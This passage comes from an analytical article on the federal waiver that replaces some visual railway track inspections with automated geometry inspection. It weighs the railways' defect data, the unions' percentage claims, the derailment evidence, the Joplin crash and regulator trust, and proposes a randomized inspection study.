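BNSF's figures allow a rough comparison of its southern territory before and after the cut in visual inspections. Before the cut, human inspectors there found 2,983 defects, calculated by subtracting the northern territory's counts from the railway's total. In the first month of weekly inspections, they found 2,560, or 14% fewer, on about half as many required visits. The second weekly visit may mostly have found defects a few days sooner, or more defects may have been waiting at each visit because nobody had found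 them earlier. The FRA would need to know how long defects had been in the track to tell which explanation is right.

A percentage that the unions often repeat has similar problems. BMWED states that automated inspection can detect only 26% of all track defects, and on the same page that 74% of the defects people find are of kinds the systems are not designed to detect. SMART-TD, another rail union, puts it as 73% of defect types. These are three different claims. If geometry accounts for about a quarter of the defect types in the rules, that does not determine its share of actual defects. In the BNSF and Union Pacific submissions, about 98% of the defects that people found were not geometry defects. The unions are right that the machines miss most kinds of defect, but 74% is not a measured miss rate.

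### Accident figures

The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reported that no derailments related to track geometry had occurred on the test territories. This is weak evidence because such derailments are rare. If a territory would average one during a test, there would be a 37% chance of none even if nothing had improved. The count also leaves out derailments with other causes, such as a failed joint, and fewer visual inspections would be most likely to increase those.

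The AAR's chief executive said that track-caused accidents reached a record low in 2025, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. The national waiver had not yet taken effect, so the record low is not evidence for it. BMWED counts three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver territory in just over a month, but doesn't give their causes or the usual number there. The FRA requires railways to report every derailment on waiver track and analyse the causes of those due to the track, which should provide better evidence.

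Four trains derailed just west of Altoona in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect. The railway told the Altoona Mirror that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and used automated ones only as a supplement. If this is true, a cut in visual inspections cannot have caused the derailments, and a year without derailments there would not have been evidence in the waiver's favour either.

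Both sides have reason to study the derailment of an Amtrak train on BNSF track at Joplin, Montana, in September 2021, which killed three people and injured 49. The NTSB blamed worn rail and other track defects, which an inspector had probably missed because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. The senators' letter also cites the NTSB's concern about relying too much on automated inspection.

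Like the bridge trials, Joplin is a reason not to assume that a visual inspection finds the defects that are present. People can overtrust a schedule of two inspections a week if the inspector has too much track to examine properly. Weekly inspections might even find more defects if inspectors used the saved time to look more closely, which is what the railways say they want. But a railway could instead assign each inspector more track, and none of the waiver's 14 conditions limits how much one person covers.

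### Trust between workers, companies and the regulator

The dispute is partly about what the railways intend to do with the technology. BMWED supports more frequent automated measurement as long as visual inspections stay at their current frequency, and calls the waiver an excuse to cut them. Its members do these inspections, so fewer inspections could mean fewer jobs, while the railways would save labour and track time. These interests help explain which figures each side publicises, but they don't show whether the figures are right.

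The union has good reason to place little trust in the railways' evidence. It reports that Union Pacific and BNSF supplied summaries instead of the full measurement data, that no Union Pacific group had complete coverage in the baseline period, and that BNSF left more than 1,000 miles untested in the first month. The FRA's conditions require railways to submit their inspection records and report gaps, so anyone can check these complaints against the waiver. Norfolk Southern described the technology to the Altoona Mirror as "proven". That is fair for measuring geometry, but the FRA says it still needs data to confirm the AAR's claims of earlier detection, fewer injuries to inspectors and greater efficiency.

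The benefit to inspectors should be properly tested, because people who inspect track can be hit by trains. A small loss in detection might be worth accepting if replacing visual inspections prevented deaths among them. The same trade-off arises with human entry into refinery vessels. BMWED points out that the first-month reports contain no approved measure of injuries. The waiver makes reporting one optional.

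One test of whether low trust is justified is whether new results could change it. BMWED backs the Secure Tracks Act, a bipartisan bill that would write twice-weekly visual inspections into law. The union says that technology should not replace inspectors "unless and until safety equivalency is clearly demonstrated", so evidence could change its position. An amendment text published by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee would go further by banning any waiver whose inspection method cannot detect every defect in the rules. Visual inspection would also fail that standard, so no test result could satisfy it.

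The FRA has given both sides reasons to doubt it. It approved the first test programmes without seeking outside views. According to The Independent, it fully implemented only five of the 81 recommendations it received from the NTSB between 2015 and 2024, although it said it was acting on or planning to act on most of those still open. Railways and workers could both reasonably ask why it refused Norfolk Southern in 2022 and then approved a similar arrangement for the whole industry in 2025, when most of the test data was already several years old. Workers could also suspect political pressure. But the FRA halved the defect limits the AAR had asked for and required weekly visual inspections, about twice as often as the AAR had proposed.

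Independent research does not settle the question. The Volpe Center, a federal transport research centre, compared visual inspection alone with visual inspection plus staffed or unattended geometry systems, according to AASHTO Journal's *Volpe Center*. All three include visual inspection, so the comparison is more useful for judging what automation adds than for deciding how often people still need to inspect the track.

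The FRA could obtain better evidence with powers it already has. It can run its own measuring vehicles over waiver track and pause the waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from a railway's. It could also choose stretches of track at random, some that the railway inspects visually once a week and some twice, and send its inspectors soon after the railway's inspection to record every type of defect. If serious defects were no more common on the weekly stretches, the union would have good reason to trust the new schedule more. If the inspectors found many more loose joints or decayed ties there, the railways would have to accept that better track geometry had not made up for fewer visits.
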